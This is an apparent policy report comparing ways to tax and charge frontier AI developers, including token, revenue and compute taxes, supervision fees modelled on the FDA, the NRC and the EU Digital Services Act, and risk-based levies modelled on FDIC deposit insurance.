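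Of the current proposals, this is the best designed for measuring frontier AI work, but its purpose is to raise money. The staff promise that it "will not end data center development" and expect the building boom to continue. The cost would also depend on when a company bought its equipment. A data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would get a 20% discount, even if it used all the equipment to train the same model. The largest companies would not get this discount.

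Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, objects that the tax would hit the least profitable operators hardest. For example, a data centre with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin makes $33 million in profit. A 3% tax on its revenue would cost $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80% of the profit, the tax would take the rest. This assumes the operator can't raise its prices. If demand is as strong as Wyden's staff describe, it could probably pass much of the tax on to its customers. But whoever bears the tax, a careful lab pays as much per chip as a reckless one. More expensive compute makes labs safer only under the conditions that Jensen and colleagues set out.

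### What the Casar bill would tax

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which he introduced in August 2026, is the most prominent proposal to tax tokens. In the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), its stated purpose is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage", and Leddy likewise describes it as a tax on tokens. In fact it has two bases. According to the summary on the bill-tracking site PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* page, a company would owe the larger of these amounts:

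- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes
- 3% of what customers pay for its AI services, plus the value of certain transactions with related companies

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the same rates. They rise if unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, exceeds 5%. Casar told the New York Times that taxing the higher of two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token (interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*).

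For most sellers, this "token tax" would in effect be a 3% tax on revenue. A company that sells $10 billion of AI services, with tokens worth the same amount, would owe $300 million based on its sales, because the calculation based on its tokens gives only $200 million. The token calculation matters only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the sales, perhaps because the company gives many of them away.

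It also matters whether the bill covers tokens that nobody buys. PRIA refers to tokens "processed", while *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, refers to the tokens companies "sell". A tax on all tokens processed could reach a lab that has its own models write code for the next generation, while a tax only on tokens sold would leave that work untaxed.

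The bill has a separate rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Casar's office, a company that deploys one pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This fits the bill's aim of funding jobs, but the tax doesn't depend on how dangerous the model or its use is. A company that used such a model to write malware would owe nothing under this rule unless it also used the model to save on staff. The tax rate also wouldn't change if models became much more dangerous while unemployment stayed low.

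### A flat charge favours expensive models

In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. He would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. Cuban expected the charge to raise about $10 billion a year at first. Even at the full 50 cents, raising that much would require taxing about 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

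If providers passed on the full 50 cents, a model that sells for 50 cents per million tokens would double in price, while one that sells for $25 would go up by only 2%. Gan cites estimates that customers buy slightly more than 1% fewer tokens when the price rises by 1%. If that held for much larger increases, customers would buy about half as many tokens from the cheap model and 2% fewer from the expensive one. If each had sold 100 million tokens before, they would now sell 50 million and 98 million, and the expensive model's share would rise from half to about two-thirds.

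Some customers would also switch to the expensive model, because a more capable model often needs fewer attempts and therefore fewer tokens. Suppose a programming job takes 40 million tokens on the cheap model and 1 million on the expensive one. Before the charge, the job costs $20 on the cheap model and $25 on the expensive one. Afterwards it costs $40 and $25.50, so the customer switches. Customers who need the same number of tokens from either model have no new reason to switch, because the expensive one still costs $24.50 more per million.

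Pushing customers toward expensive models is a bad result if the most capable models are also the most dangerous, though an expensive model may have better safeguards than the cheap one it replaces. The charge would also increase sales of the most advanced models relative to the rest, which would increase the reward for developing the next one. Customers who don't need that much capability could avoid the charge by moving to an exempt open-source model, where there may be nobody watching for misuse.

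The charge doesn't fit Cuban's own aim of saving electricity very well either. Cuban hoped it would encourage companies to send easy questions to smaller models, but the rate would be 50 cents per million tokens whichever model produced them. If a typical query uses 750 tokens and 0.34 watt-hours, a million tokens take about 0.45 kilowatt-hours. Virginia's tax on that much power is half a cent, so Cuban's charge could be a hundred times as large without varying with the power each model uses.

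A percentage tax avoids the bias towards expensive models because it raises both prices by the same proportion. At 3%, the tax on a million tokens is 1.5 cents for the cheap model and 75 cents for the expensive one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. Osmonbekov also reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10% on the tokens it uses.

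Small differences in the wording of a flat charge can greatly change the amount of tax owed. Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" they process, but gave no figure, according to Bloomberg Government. If the unit were a token and the charge were a hundredth of a cent, the tax on a million tokens would be $100, which is four times the price of the expensive model and 200 times Cuban's maximum.

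### Checking the count

Developers already count tokens to bill their customers, but a tax authority would need a way to check the numbers. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on token sales, with an exemption for smaller AI companies, and give most of the checking to the cloud companies whose chips run the models. They describe three steps:

1. In a *black-box* check, the cloud company keeps its own record of token use without looking inside the model, and the tax authority compares this record with what the developer reported.
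2. If that fails, the authority applies a standard rate. It works out how many tokens each type of model normally uses, with separate figures for different languages, and taxes the developer on that amount. The idea comes from Norway's taxes on oil.
3. If the authority can't set a reliable standard either, the developer has to open its systems to outside auditors, who can see how the model generates each answer. This is a *white-box* audit.

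For example, if a type of model normally uses 2,000 tokens per answer but a developer reports 1,000, the authority could charge the developer for 2,000. This limits underreporting, but it may also punish a developer that has found a way to give shorter answers. The more often the authority charges for the normal amount instead of the reported one, the less reason developers have to save tokens.

Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as highly auditable but admit that the first two steps are unsolved research problems. Today the authority would have to go straight to white-box audits, which they intended as a last resort because companies want to protect their trade secrets. There is also no independent cloud company to check the figures if the developer owns the data centre, as Google does. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own chips doesn't appear in anyone else's records.

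The records a tax generates might do more for safety than the tax itself. A government that received reliable data on who was training large models, and where, could inspect those companies even if the tax rate were close to zero. But Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objected to Cuban's proposal partly because the government would have to build a system to track all AI use, Digital Today reported.

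### The compute that no customer buys

Even perfect token counts would cover only a small part of what a frontier lab does. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, Gan found that at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In 2025, the share was at least 62%. This spending went to research, model development, free users and the company's own use of its models. Some of it was safety work, but the accounts don't show how much.

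Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and uses $2.7 billion of it to serve paying customers, earning $5.4 billion in sales. A 3% tax on those sales raises $162 million and leaves the other $7.3 billion of compute untaxed. If the lab moves $100 million of compute from serving customers to training its next model, it loses $200 million in sales and saves $6 million in tax. The saving is small compared with the lost sales, but it still rewards the lab for doing more of the research that a safety tax is meant to slow.

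A tax of 1.62% on all the lab's compute would raise the same $162 million, of which $118 million would come from compute that no customer pays for. The lab would not lower its tax bill by moving chips from customers to research. This makes Wyden's tax base better suited to safety than a tax on token sales, although neither would do much at such low rates.

If free users account for a large part of the 73%, the token tax misses less research than it appears to. A tax on all compute would make free services more expensive to offer.

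### Final services or productive inputs

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about what to tax. As wages become a smaller part of the economy, they want governments to raise money without discouraging the investment that drives growth. They would tax AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a consumer chatbot or a robot delivery, and exempt AI that businesses use to produce other goods or services. They oppose taxing chips and compute, which they compare to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution.

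Their main reason is pyramiding, the build-up of tax along a supply chain. Companies may respond by choosing a worse way of making something because it involves fewer taxable purchases. A tax on the final sale avoids this. Casar defended taxing businesses by arguing that AI use would rise along with unemployment, while corporate profits might not. If so, the tax would raise more money when workers needed it, but companies might still choose worse production methods to reduce their tax.

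A tax meant to improve safety needs different exemptions. Korinek and Lockwood focus on revenue and growth, and their framework doesn't include catastrophic harm. They would exempt AI systems used in research, which would include a lab's use of AI to build more powerful AI. If the harm comes from that work, a tax on final sales wouldn't apply to the activity that causes it. In the example above, if consumers bought a fifth of the lab's $5.4 billion of services, a 3% tax limited to final sales would raise only $32 million, almost all of it from people using chatbots.

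The two economists make an exception for the distant future. If AI systems ran companies on their own and reinvested nearly everything they earned, human consumption would be too small a tax base, and governments might have to tax the resources those systems accumulated. The tax would still be meant to raise revenue, but it would fall much closer to the AI systems that people might lose control of. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

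### How blunt a compute tax would be

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argues that a tax on computing power would slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, which AI already helps with (PYMNTS, *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground*, 2026). This is a strong objection to a high tax on all compute, but a weaker one to a tax on only the largest training runs, because a weather model needs far less compute than a frontier language model.

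The think tank ITIF adds four objections in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. The first two concern jobs and public revenue. ITIF thinks at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation, and calculates that labour's share of income, now about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. If ITIF is right, there is less need for the Casar bill, but that doesn't affect whether a tax could prevent a disaster. The other two objections are that a tax would slow productivity growth and send investment abroad. Both matter for safety, because a tax that moves the same training runs to another country has costs and no benefit.

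A 3% tax is probably too low to do much harm to drug discovery or to do much to restrain a lab that expects its next model to be worth billions. The sponsors have mostly chosen to raise revenue rather than restrain labs. Wyden's staff expect construction to continue, Casar says the tax "starts out quite low", and Virginia refunds whatever it collects above its cap.

Better efficiency makes restraint even harder. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer halves the number of operations this takes, a tax per operation raises half as much, while a tax per token raises the same amount. Even with a 10% tax on compute, the customer would pay 45% less for the same output than before the tax and the improvement.

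The tax base may keep growing despite efficiency gains, because people use more of something when it becomes cheaper. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold while the industry's total emissions kept rising, and that the energy used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2020. Efficiency may therefore be less of a threat to revenue than Gordon and Patel suggest. The threat to safety is greater, because the tax on any given level of capability keeps falling unless the government raises the rate.

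### Tradable compute allowances

A government could also limit compute and let companies trade the right to use it. Bornstein and Bedi propose this for the compute used to serve customers. Each large company would receive free allowances based on how much computing it does and how much power a standard says that work should take. If the standard were 90 units of power for a given amount of work and a company needed only 80, it could sell allowances for the other 10 to a less efficient rival.

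In their model, a company uses fewer operations when it can sell its spare allowances, because each operation then costs it the sale price as well as the electricity. The number of allowances is fixed in the proof, but under their allocation rule a company that does more computing gets more of them. This weakens the reason to cut back and means total computing could keep growing. They adopted this rule to protect large companies' existing business and to discourage those companies from moving abroad.

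Bornstein and Bedi want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, so they leave training out of their proposal, believing that a cap on it would hurt research. For safety, leaving out training has the same flaw as a tax on token sales. A trading system for large training runs would target the source of the risk more directly, but it would also let the richest lab buy up allowances and use them for a single very large run.

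### Exempting safety research

A tax on all compute would also make safety research more expensive. Exempting that research seems sensible, but it would give labs an incentive to mislabel other work as safety research. Suppose a lab with $10 billion of compute faces a 10% tax and uses 5% of its compute for safety. The exemption saves it $50 million. If the lab also mislabels another fifth of its compute as safety research, it saves another $200 million. The incentive to mislabel grows with the tax rate, so the exemption is least reliable when the tax is high enough to change what labs do.

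Even an honest lab would have trouble separating safety research from capability research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also more useful and easier to sell. Gan notes that this distinction is harder to make than the one between training and ordinary use, and that genuine safety work can advance capabilities faster.

Gan's simulations suggest that this overlap matters a lot. The regulator in the model must fix each use's share of compute before knowing how safety research works. If safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the best fixed rule with a modest limit on lost customer services leaves the chance of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with a similar rule. If the regulator doesn't know whether the overlap exists, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Learning whether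 safety research also advances capabilities would eliminate that worst case, but learning how productive the research is wouldn't reduce it.

An exemption based on who uses the compute would be easier to enforce than one based on the purpose of the research. For instance, a lab could pay no tax on compute it gives to independent safety researchers, and an auditor could confirm who they are and how many hours they used. This exemption would not cover safety work that requires access to a lab's most closely guarded models, unless outside researchers could do it on the lab's own systems. A tax credit for published safety research would cover some of that work, but it would also reward labs for publishing findings that help others build more powerful models.

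## Licence and supervision fees

Drug companies, nuclear plants and large online platforms already pay fees to the regulators that supervise them. Some US states now have laws on overseeing AI developers, and New York's law also requires developers to pay such fees.

### A licence, a fee and the cost of complying

A restaurant might need a permit to open, which costs $500 a year, and have to spend $20,000 on its kitchen to qualify. The permit, the fee and the kitchen spending serve different purposes, though people often group them together as the cost of regulation. The permit lets the city close a restaurant that has rats, and the fee helps pay the inspector who finds them. The kitchen spending makes the food safer and is by far the largest burden on the owner.

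Suppose 200 restaurants each pay a $500 licence fee. The $100,000 pays for one inspector, who visits each restaurant once a year, so a kitchen that becomes dangerous stays open for six months on average before anyone notices. If the city doubles the fee and hires a second inspector, the average falls to three months. Hardly any owner would close over another $500, so the gain in safety comes from the inspections.

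The city could pay its inspectors from general taxes instead, but the inspectors would then compete with schools and roads for money every year. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the AI sector would give its regulators a steadier income. They also point out that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts, and a fee solves that problem only if the law lets the regulator pay higher salaries.

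Fees can also weaken a regulator by encouraging *regulatory capture*, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. A regulator funded by an industry may hesitate to shut down a company that pays large fees, or may promise quicker approvals to keep the money coming. The danger is greater if the companies help decide whether the fee continues, or if the regulator's budget rises with the industry's sales.

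### What drug companies pay

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992, when Congress introduced fees to speed up decisions. In the 2026 fiscal year, according to the FDA, an application that needed clinical data cost $4,682,003, and one that didn't cost half as much. Companies also owed $442,213 a year for each prescription drug product in the programme. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) explains that different strengths of the same drug can count as separate products, up to five per application. A drug sold in five strengths could therefore cost its maker about $2.2 million a year in these fees.

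The FDA sets its fees to meet a revenue target, with 20% coming from application fees and 80% from yearly fees. To set the application fee, it divides that 20% by the number of paying applications it expects, based on a ten-year average. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base target for 2027 at $1.52 billion, before adjustments for inflation and other factors. A fifth of that is about $303 million, or 66 full application fees. The base rose by almost 6% from 2026, yet the application fee fell by 1.7% to $4,600,753. Lachman Consultants suggests that a recent rise in paying applications may be one reason, since more companies would then share the cost.

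Setting the revenue target first removes a financial incentive for the FDA to approve more drugs. More approvals lower the yearly fee on each product, but the agency's total income stays about the same. The industry's influence comes from the renewal process. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* notes that Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current authority runs out in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with drug companies over how quickly it will review their applications. Because the agency would lose much of its budget if the talks failed, it is in a poor position to ask for more time.

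The fees seem to have done what Congress wanted. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. But the deadlines may have led to some bad decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data behind that result.

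The two findings are compatible. More reviewers can make a review both faster and better, while a deadline can push the same reviewers to approve something they still have doubts about. An AI regulator could charge fees without promising deadlines, and it would have less reason to promise them than a drug regulator does. Patients may die waiting for a good drug, so speed has a large benefit in medicine. Delaying an AI model has drawbacks too, but in the race models described earlier, going more slowly is one of the main ways to reduce the risk.

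The FDA waives the application fee for a company's first drug if the company has fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, and no approved drug on the market. That waiver is valuable to a start-up with no sales. For most other applicants, the $4.6 million fee is small compared with the cost of the clinical trials they must run anyway. If US drug regulation keeps companies out, the trials are a much more likely reason than the fee.

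### What nuclear companies pay

US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover about 100% of its annual budget, apart from certain excluded costs, from the companies it regulates. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) implements that law. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts the 2026 budget at $971.5 million, of which companies pay $818.8 million. Annual fees make up more than three-quarters of the companies' payments, and charges for particular services, such as reviewing an application, make up the rest.

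A company owes $5,554,000 a year for each operating power reactor, plus $325,000 for spent fuel storage and decommissioning. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the fees add less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each. Companies that use radioactive sources to X-ray pipes and welds owe $34,300 a year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges applicants by the hour. The standard rate is $337, up $19 from the year before, and developers of advanced reactors pay $154 for certain work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. A review that takes 50,000 hours would cost the applicant $16.9 million at the standard rate and $7.7 million at the reduced one. An unfamiliar design is likely to take more hours to review than a familiar one, so without a discount its developer would probably pay more.

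Taxpayers, rather than existing plants, cover the costs behind the discount, because Congress excluded those costs from what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover. The NRC (2026) also widened the relief for facilities that don't generate power, such as those that produce medical isotopes, to keep their annual fees fair and stable. Fees can change sharply when few companies share a cost. If ten companies split a $50 million bill, each owes $5 million, but if two of them close, the other eight owe $6.25 million each. An AI regulator would have the same problem because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

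Another weakness of hourly billing is that a slow regulator earns more from each application. The 2026 rule therefore sets fixed caps on service fees, as an executive order required. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that the caps would make costs more predictable and encourage efficiency. They may also discourage a lengthy review of an unusual design, because the Commission cannot charge the applicant for work beyond the cap.

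The NRC expects the lower fees to help new companies enter the industry, but reactors take so long to license and build that nobody could have tested this forecast yet. A company that saves $9 million on a review still has to design the reactor, show that it is safe and pay for its construction.

### What online platforms pay in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for their own supervision. A service falls under these rules once about 10% of the EU's population uses it each month. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation:

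1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost the following year.
2. It divides that amount among the services according to their monthly users and the number of days in the year that the rules applied to them.
3. It caps each company's total at 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year.
4. It adds whatever the capped companies don't pay to the bills of the others, and repeats this until it has covered the full cost.

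Suppose supervision costs €50 million and three companies have 100 million, 200 million and 200 million users. They would owe €10 million, €20 million and €20 million. If the third company makes no profit, its cap is zero and the other two cover its €20 million in proportion to their users, which raises their fees to €16.7 million and €33.3 million. If the first company makes a profit of €30 billion, its cap is €15 million, so the second company also pays the remaining €1.7 million.

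Companies that would pay for others objected before the system began. CCIA (2023), a trade group for technology companies, argued that a service should not have to pay the part of another's fee that exceeded its cap. The complaint is fair, because an unprofitable platform with 200 million users needs as much supervision as a profitable one of the same size. But the cap also lets a young company grow very large without the fee becoming a serious burden. The NRC's discount moves the cost to taxpayers instead, so it gives established companies no reason to resent a newcomer.

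The rule already matters for AI because the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A designation takes effect four months after the Commission notifies the company, so the first fee can cover at most about a month of 2026. If OpenAI made a loss in the previous financial year, it would owe nothing for that month, and companies such as Google and Meta would pay for its supervision.

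### What the European fee has bought

The European Commission collected €54.8 million in fees for 2026 at the end of 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Every company paid on time. The fees collected in 2024 paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff in 2025, along with software, technical experts and studies of subjects such as financial scams and the protection of minors.

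With those staff, the Commission sent platforms more than 80 requests for information in 2025, opened four formal proceedings and issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X. That fine was more than twice what all the platforms paid in fees that year. Investigations and fines don't prove that platforms are safer, and the report doesn't measure whether users came to less harm.

The fees also raised more money than the Commission could use. It had expected to spend €58.2 million on this work in 2025 but spent €42.6 million. Lower staff costs accounted for about half of the difference, because many of the 80 people it recruited that year started later than planned. The Commission will subtract the surplus from the cost estimate it uses to set a later year's fees. A new AI regulator would probably find hiring even harder, because it would compete with AI companies for staff.

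A newcomer pays no fee until a tenth of the EU uses its service, and may pay nothing after that until it makes a profit, so the fee is unlikely to deter entry. The accompanying duties are a heavier burden because a platform must assess and reduce the risks it creates, commission independent audits and give researchers access to data. If it breaks the rules, it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with €10 billion in turnover and €2 billion in profit, the fee is at most €1 million and the fine up to €600 million.

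### The court cases over counting users

The fee depends on how many users each platform has, and platforms count them in different ways. For the 2023 fee, the Commission used a single method based on figures from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. Meta and TikTok sued, and TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own figures, or asked for more information if it found those lacking.

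In September 2025, the EU General Court accepted in *TikTok Technology v Commission* that a common method was needed for measuring platforms' size. Each platform's fee depends on its size relative to the others, so measuring them differently would divide the fees unfairly. But the Commission had put the method in an annex to each company's bill. The court ruled that a matter this important belonged in a *delegated act*, a form of EU legislation to which the European Parliament and national governments can object before it takes effect.

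The General Court annulled the 2023 supervision fee bills for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok but found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. It left the bills in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could properly adopt the method for calculating the fees (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission appealed against the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*). By March 2026 both judgments were under appeal, so the 12 months had not begun.

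More cases followed, and by the end of March 2026 companies had eleven under way over fees from three years. The latest came from Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) lists the use of group-wide profits among their objections. The sums are small for most of these companies. Meta, for example, expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

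Lawsuits like these can take up a regulator's time, but they are also a sign that the platforms have less influence over this fee than drug companies have over theirs. The Commission sets the total from its own estimate, and the fee doesn't expire every five years. Platforms that object to their bill have to pay it first and then challenge it in court. A law creating an AI fee should specify the method of measurement from the start, particularly if the fee depends on something as hard to count as users, tokens or compute.

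### Licences for AI developers

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced general-purpose AI models. The commenter who criticised Sammet and Wale's training tax wanted an international body to issue similar permits. In both cases, the safety gain would come from the body's power to refuse permission, and a fee would pay for the staff who decide on applications.

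A licence fee is less useful if officials can't refuse the licence. If a lab can get its licence by filling in a form, an expensive licence is just a tax. If officials can refuse but have no money for experts, they will probably have to rely on what the lab tells them.

New York's RAISE Act requires a fee but not a full licence. From January 2027, under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Every two years, the developer must renew the statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It does not have to show that its model is safe before developing, deploying or operating it.

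Developers pay the charge only if they have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company with less revenue that trains an equally powerful model still has to report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to pay the charge or publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. This leaves a safety gap, because a lab with $10 billion from investors and no product could train one of the most capable models in the world and stay below the revenue threshold.

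The money goes to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The amended act gives the office broad powers to make and enforce rules, as DWT explains. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours. The largest developers must also send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. These summaries could be the most useful documents the fee pays the office to read, because a lab may use its strongest models for research long before it sells them. But the fee covers only the cost of administering the act, and the act doesn't require the office to test models itself.

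The European Commission spends about €1.8 million a year supervising each platform. At that rate, supervising six developers would cost about €11 million a year. An equal share of that would be less than half a per cent of revenue for even the smallest developer that New York charges.

The penalty for ignoring the charge is small too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts it at $1,000 a day while a developer operates without filing, on top of whatever it owes. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to be covered. Fines for other violations, such as failing to report an incident or breaking the company's own safety plan, can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendments, these limits were ten times higher.

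### Who pays in California and Illinois

California's SB 53 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's law and requires the same published safety plans. It has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement and doesn't bill developers for the state's work. Companies report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and taxpayers pay for handling them. The office therefore doesn't depend on the industry's money, but it has to compete for its budget with everything else the state does, including wildfire and earthquake response.

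Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An audit can cost a company more than New York's fee, because the auditors may need access to its models, records and staff. It can also do more for safety if the auditors know what to look for. The risk of capture depends on who hires them, because an auditor chosen and paid by the developer may lose the client if it finds too many problems.

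An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that this worry is justified. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone. A chimney reading is also easier to check than a judgement about whether an AI model might deceive its developer.

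A state could copy the arrangement by charging every developer a fee and choosing the auditors itself. The companies would still pay, but no auditor would depend on a particular company for its next contract.

The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside audits. Because the accord is voluntary, a developer can avoid any fee by declining to sign, and a careful company that signed would bear a cost that a less careful rival avoided. If signatories paid their own auditors, the audits would involve the same conflict of interest as those of the factories in Gujarat.

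### Equal shares, hours or revenue

New York's act requires developers to pay "pro rata shares" but does not specify what the shares are based on. That choice makes a large difference to what each developer pays. Suppose an oversight office costs $12 million a year and supervises three developers. Its staff spend 20,000 hours on the largest, 10,000 on the middle one and 30,000 on the smallest, whose records are disorganized and whose models keep failing tests.

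| Developer's revenue | Equal shares | Hourly fee of $200 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $4 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| $9 billion | $4 million | $2 million | $1.8 million |
| $1 billion | $4 million | $6 million | $0.2 million |

Equal shares are the easiest to calculate, and no company can lower its bill by rearranging its accounts. But the smallest developer pays 0.4% of its revenue, while the largest pays 0.008%. Equal shares also give none of the three a reason to be more careful.

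The hourly fee comes closest to rewarding safety, because the third developer could save money by keeping better records and fixing its models. But it could also save money by telling the office less, since reporting a worrying test result invites more questions and the developer pays for the time spent on them. The office could reduce this problem by billing hours only for work that every developer must go through, such as a standard set of tests, and paying for investigations from the common budget.

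Splitting the bill by revenue burdens small developers least, and tax authorities already know how to check the figures. But revenue is a poor guide to how much supervision a company needs. In the example, the developer that takes up half of the office's time pays less than 2% of the office's costs.

A share of a fixed budget is also different from a fixed percentage of sales. In the example, the revenue shares equal 0.02% of sales for all three developers. If the law fixed that rate permanently and the industry's revenue tripled, the office's budget would rise from $12 million to $36 million without a vote. The office could keep up more easily with a fast-growing industry, but it would lose money whenever it delayed a popular model. A regulator that sets its budget first and then divides the cost among the companies doesn't have that conflict of interest, as long as someone other than the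 companies approves the budget.

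## Charges that rise with risk

The supervision fees in New York and the European Union pay for a regulator's work, so a developer can't lower its bill by being more careful. A risk-based levy would reward care, if someone can measure the risk. Experience with banks offers a test of the idea. US banks have paid a risk-based charge since 1993, and several European countries began taxing banks' borrowing after the 2008 financial crisis.

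### How the levy would work

A regulator would have to do five things:

1. Choose an indicator of danger, such as how easily an outsider could steal a developer's models.
2. Measure it at each developer through tests, inspections or audited reports.
3. Turn the result into a score, and the score into a charge.
4. Repeat the measurement regularly, and change the indicator if it stops tracking the danger.
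5. Cut the charge promptly when a developer becomes safer.

The simplest formula is:

charge = rate × exposure × risk score

Exposure is how much of an activity a company does, and the risk score is how dangerous each unit of that activity is. Suppose a lab spends $4 billion a year on compute, the rate is 5%, and the score runs from 0 to 1. With a score of 0.6, the lab owes $120 million. Better protection against theft would cost it $30 million a year and lower its score to 0.4, which would cut the levy to $80 million. After paying for the protection, the lab would save $10 million a year.

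At a 3% rate, the same improvement would save only $24 million, and the lab would have no financial reason to make it. The break-even rate is 3.75%. If a smaller lab with $1 billion of compute needed the same $30 million of protection, it would save only $10 million at the 5% rate.

The score fixes a flaw in the textbook tax, which gives a lab no reason to make each unit of development less harmful. But the lab gains only from improvements that the score measures. If it spent the $30 million studying whether its models deceive users, and the score didn't measure deception, its levy would stay at $120 million even if that research prevented far more harm.

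### What US banks pay for deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails, using premiums it collects from banks. Until 1993, every bank paid the same rate. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) explains that a bank could therefore take more risk while other banks shared the cost. After a wave of failures in the 1980s, Congress told the FDIC to charge riskier banks more.

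The FDIC sorted banks into nine groups based on their capital and their examination ratings. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Government examiners rated each bank after reviewing its loans, management and finances. The FDIC thought examiners' judgement was more accurate than published accounts alone, but it also wanted a weak bank to be able to cut its premium at once by raising capital, which is easy to verify.

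The scores tracked the risk of failure well. Garnett and colleagues report that 0.77% of banks in the safest group failed within five years, compared with 28.84% in the riskiest. The data run from 1985 to 2000, so they include years before the new premiums began. They show that the FDIC could tell safe banks from risky ones, but they don't show that the premiums made any bank safer.

The FDIC's premiums varied much less than the risk. The safest banks paid 23 cents per $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31 cents, although the riskiest were 37 times as likely to fail. The FDIC needed money from the many healthy banks to rebuild its fund, and it feared that very high premiums would push weak banks into failure.

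An AI regulator would have less reason than a deposit insurer to be lenient with the worst performers. A bank's failure is the event that deposit insurance pays for, whereas an AI lab can go out of business without causing a disaster.

The incentive almost disappeared once the fund was full. A 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging highly rated banks with plenty of capital while the fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. For about ten years, more than 95% of banks paid nothing. A bank could become riskier without paying more, as long as it stayed in the top group. A levy meant to change behaviour has to continue after it has raised enough money.

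Congress lifted the restriction in 2006. From 2007, the safest banks paid 5 to 7 basis points and the riskiest paid 43, still well below the cost of past failures in the riskiest group. By 2026, established community banks faced initial rates of 5 to 32 basis points, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

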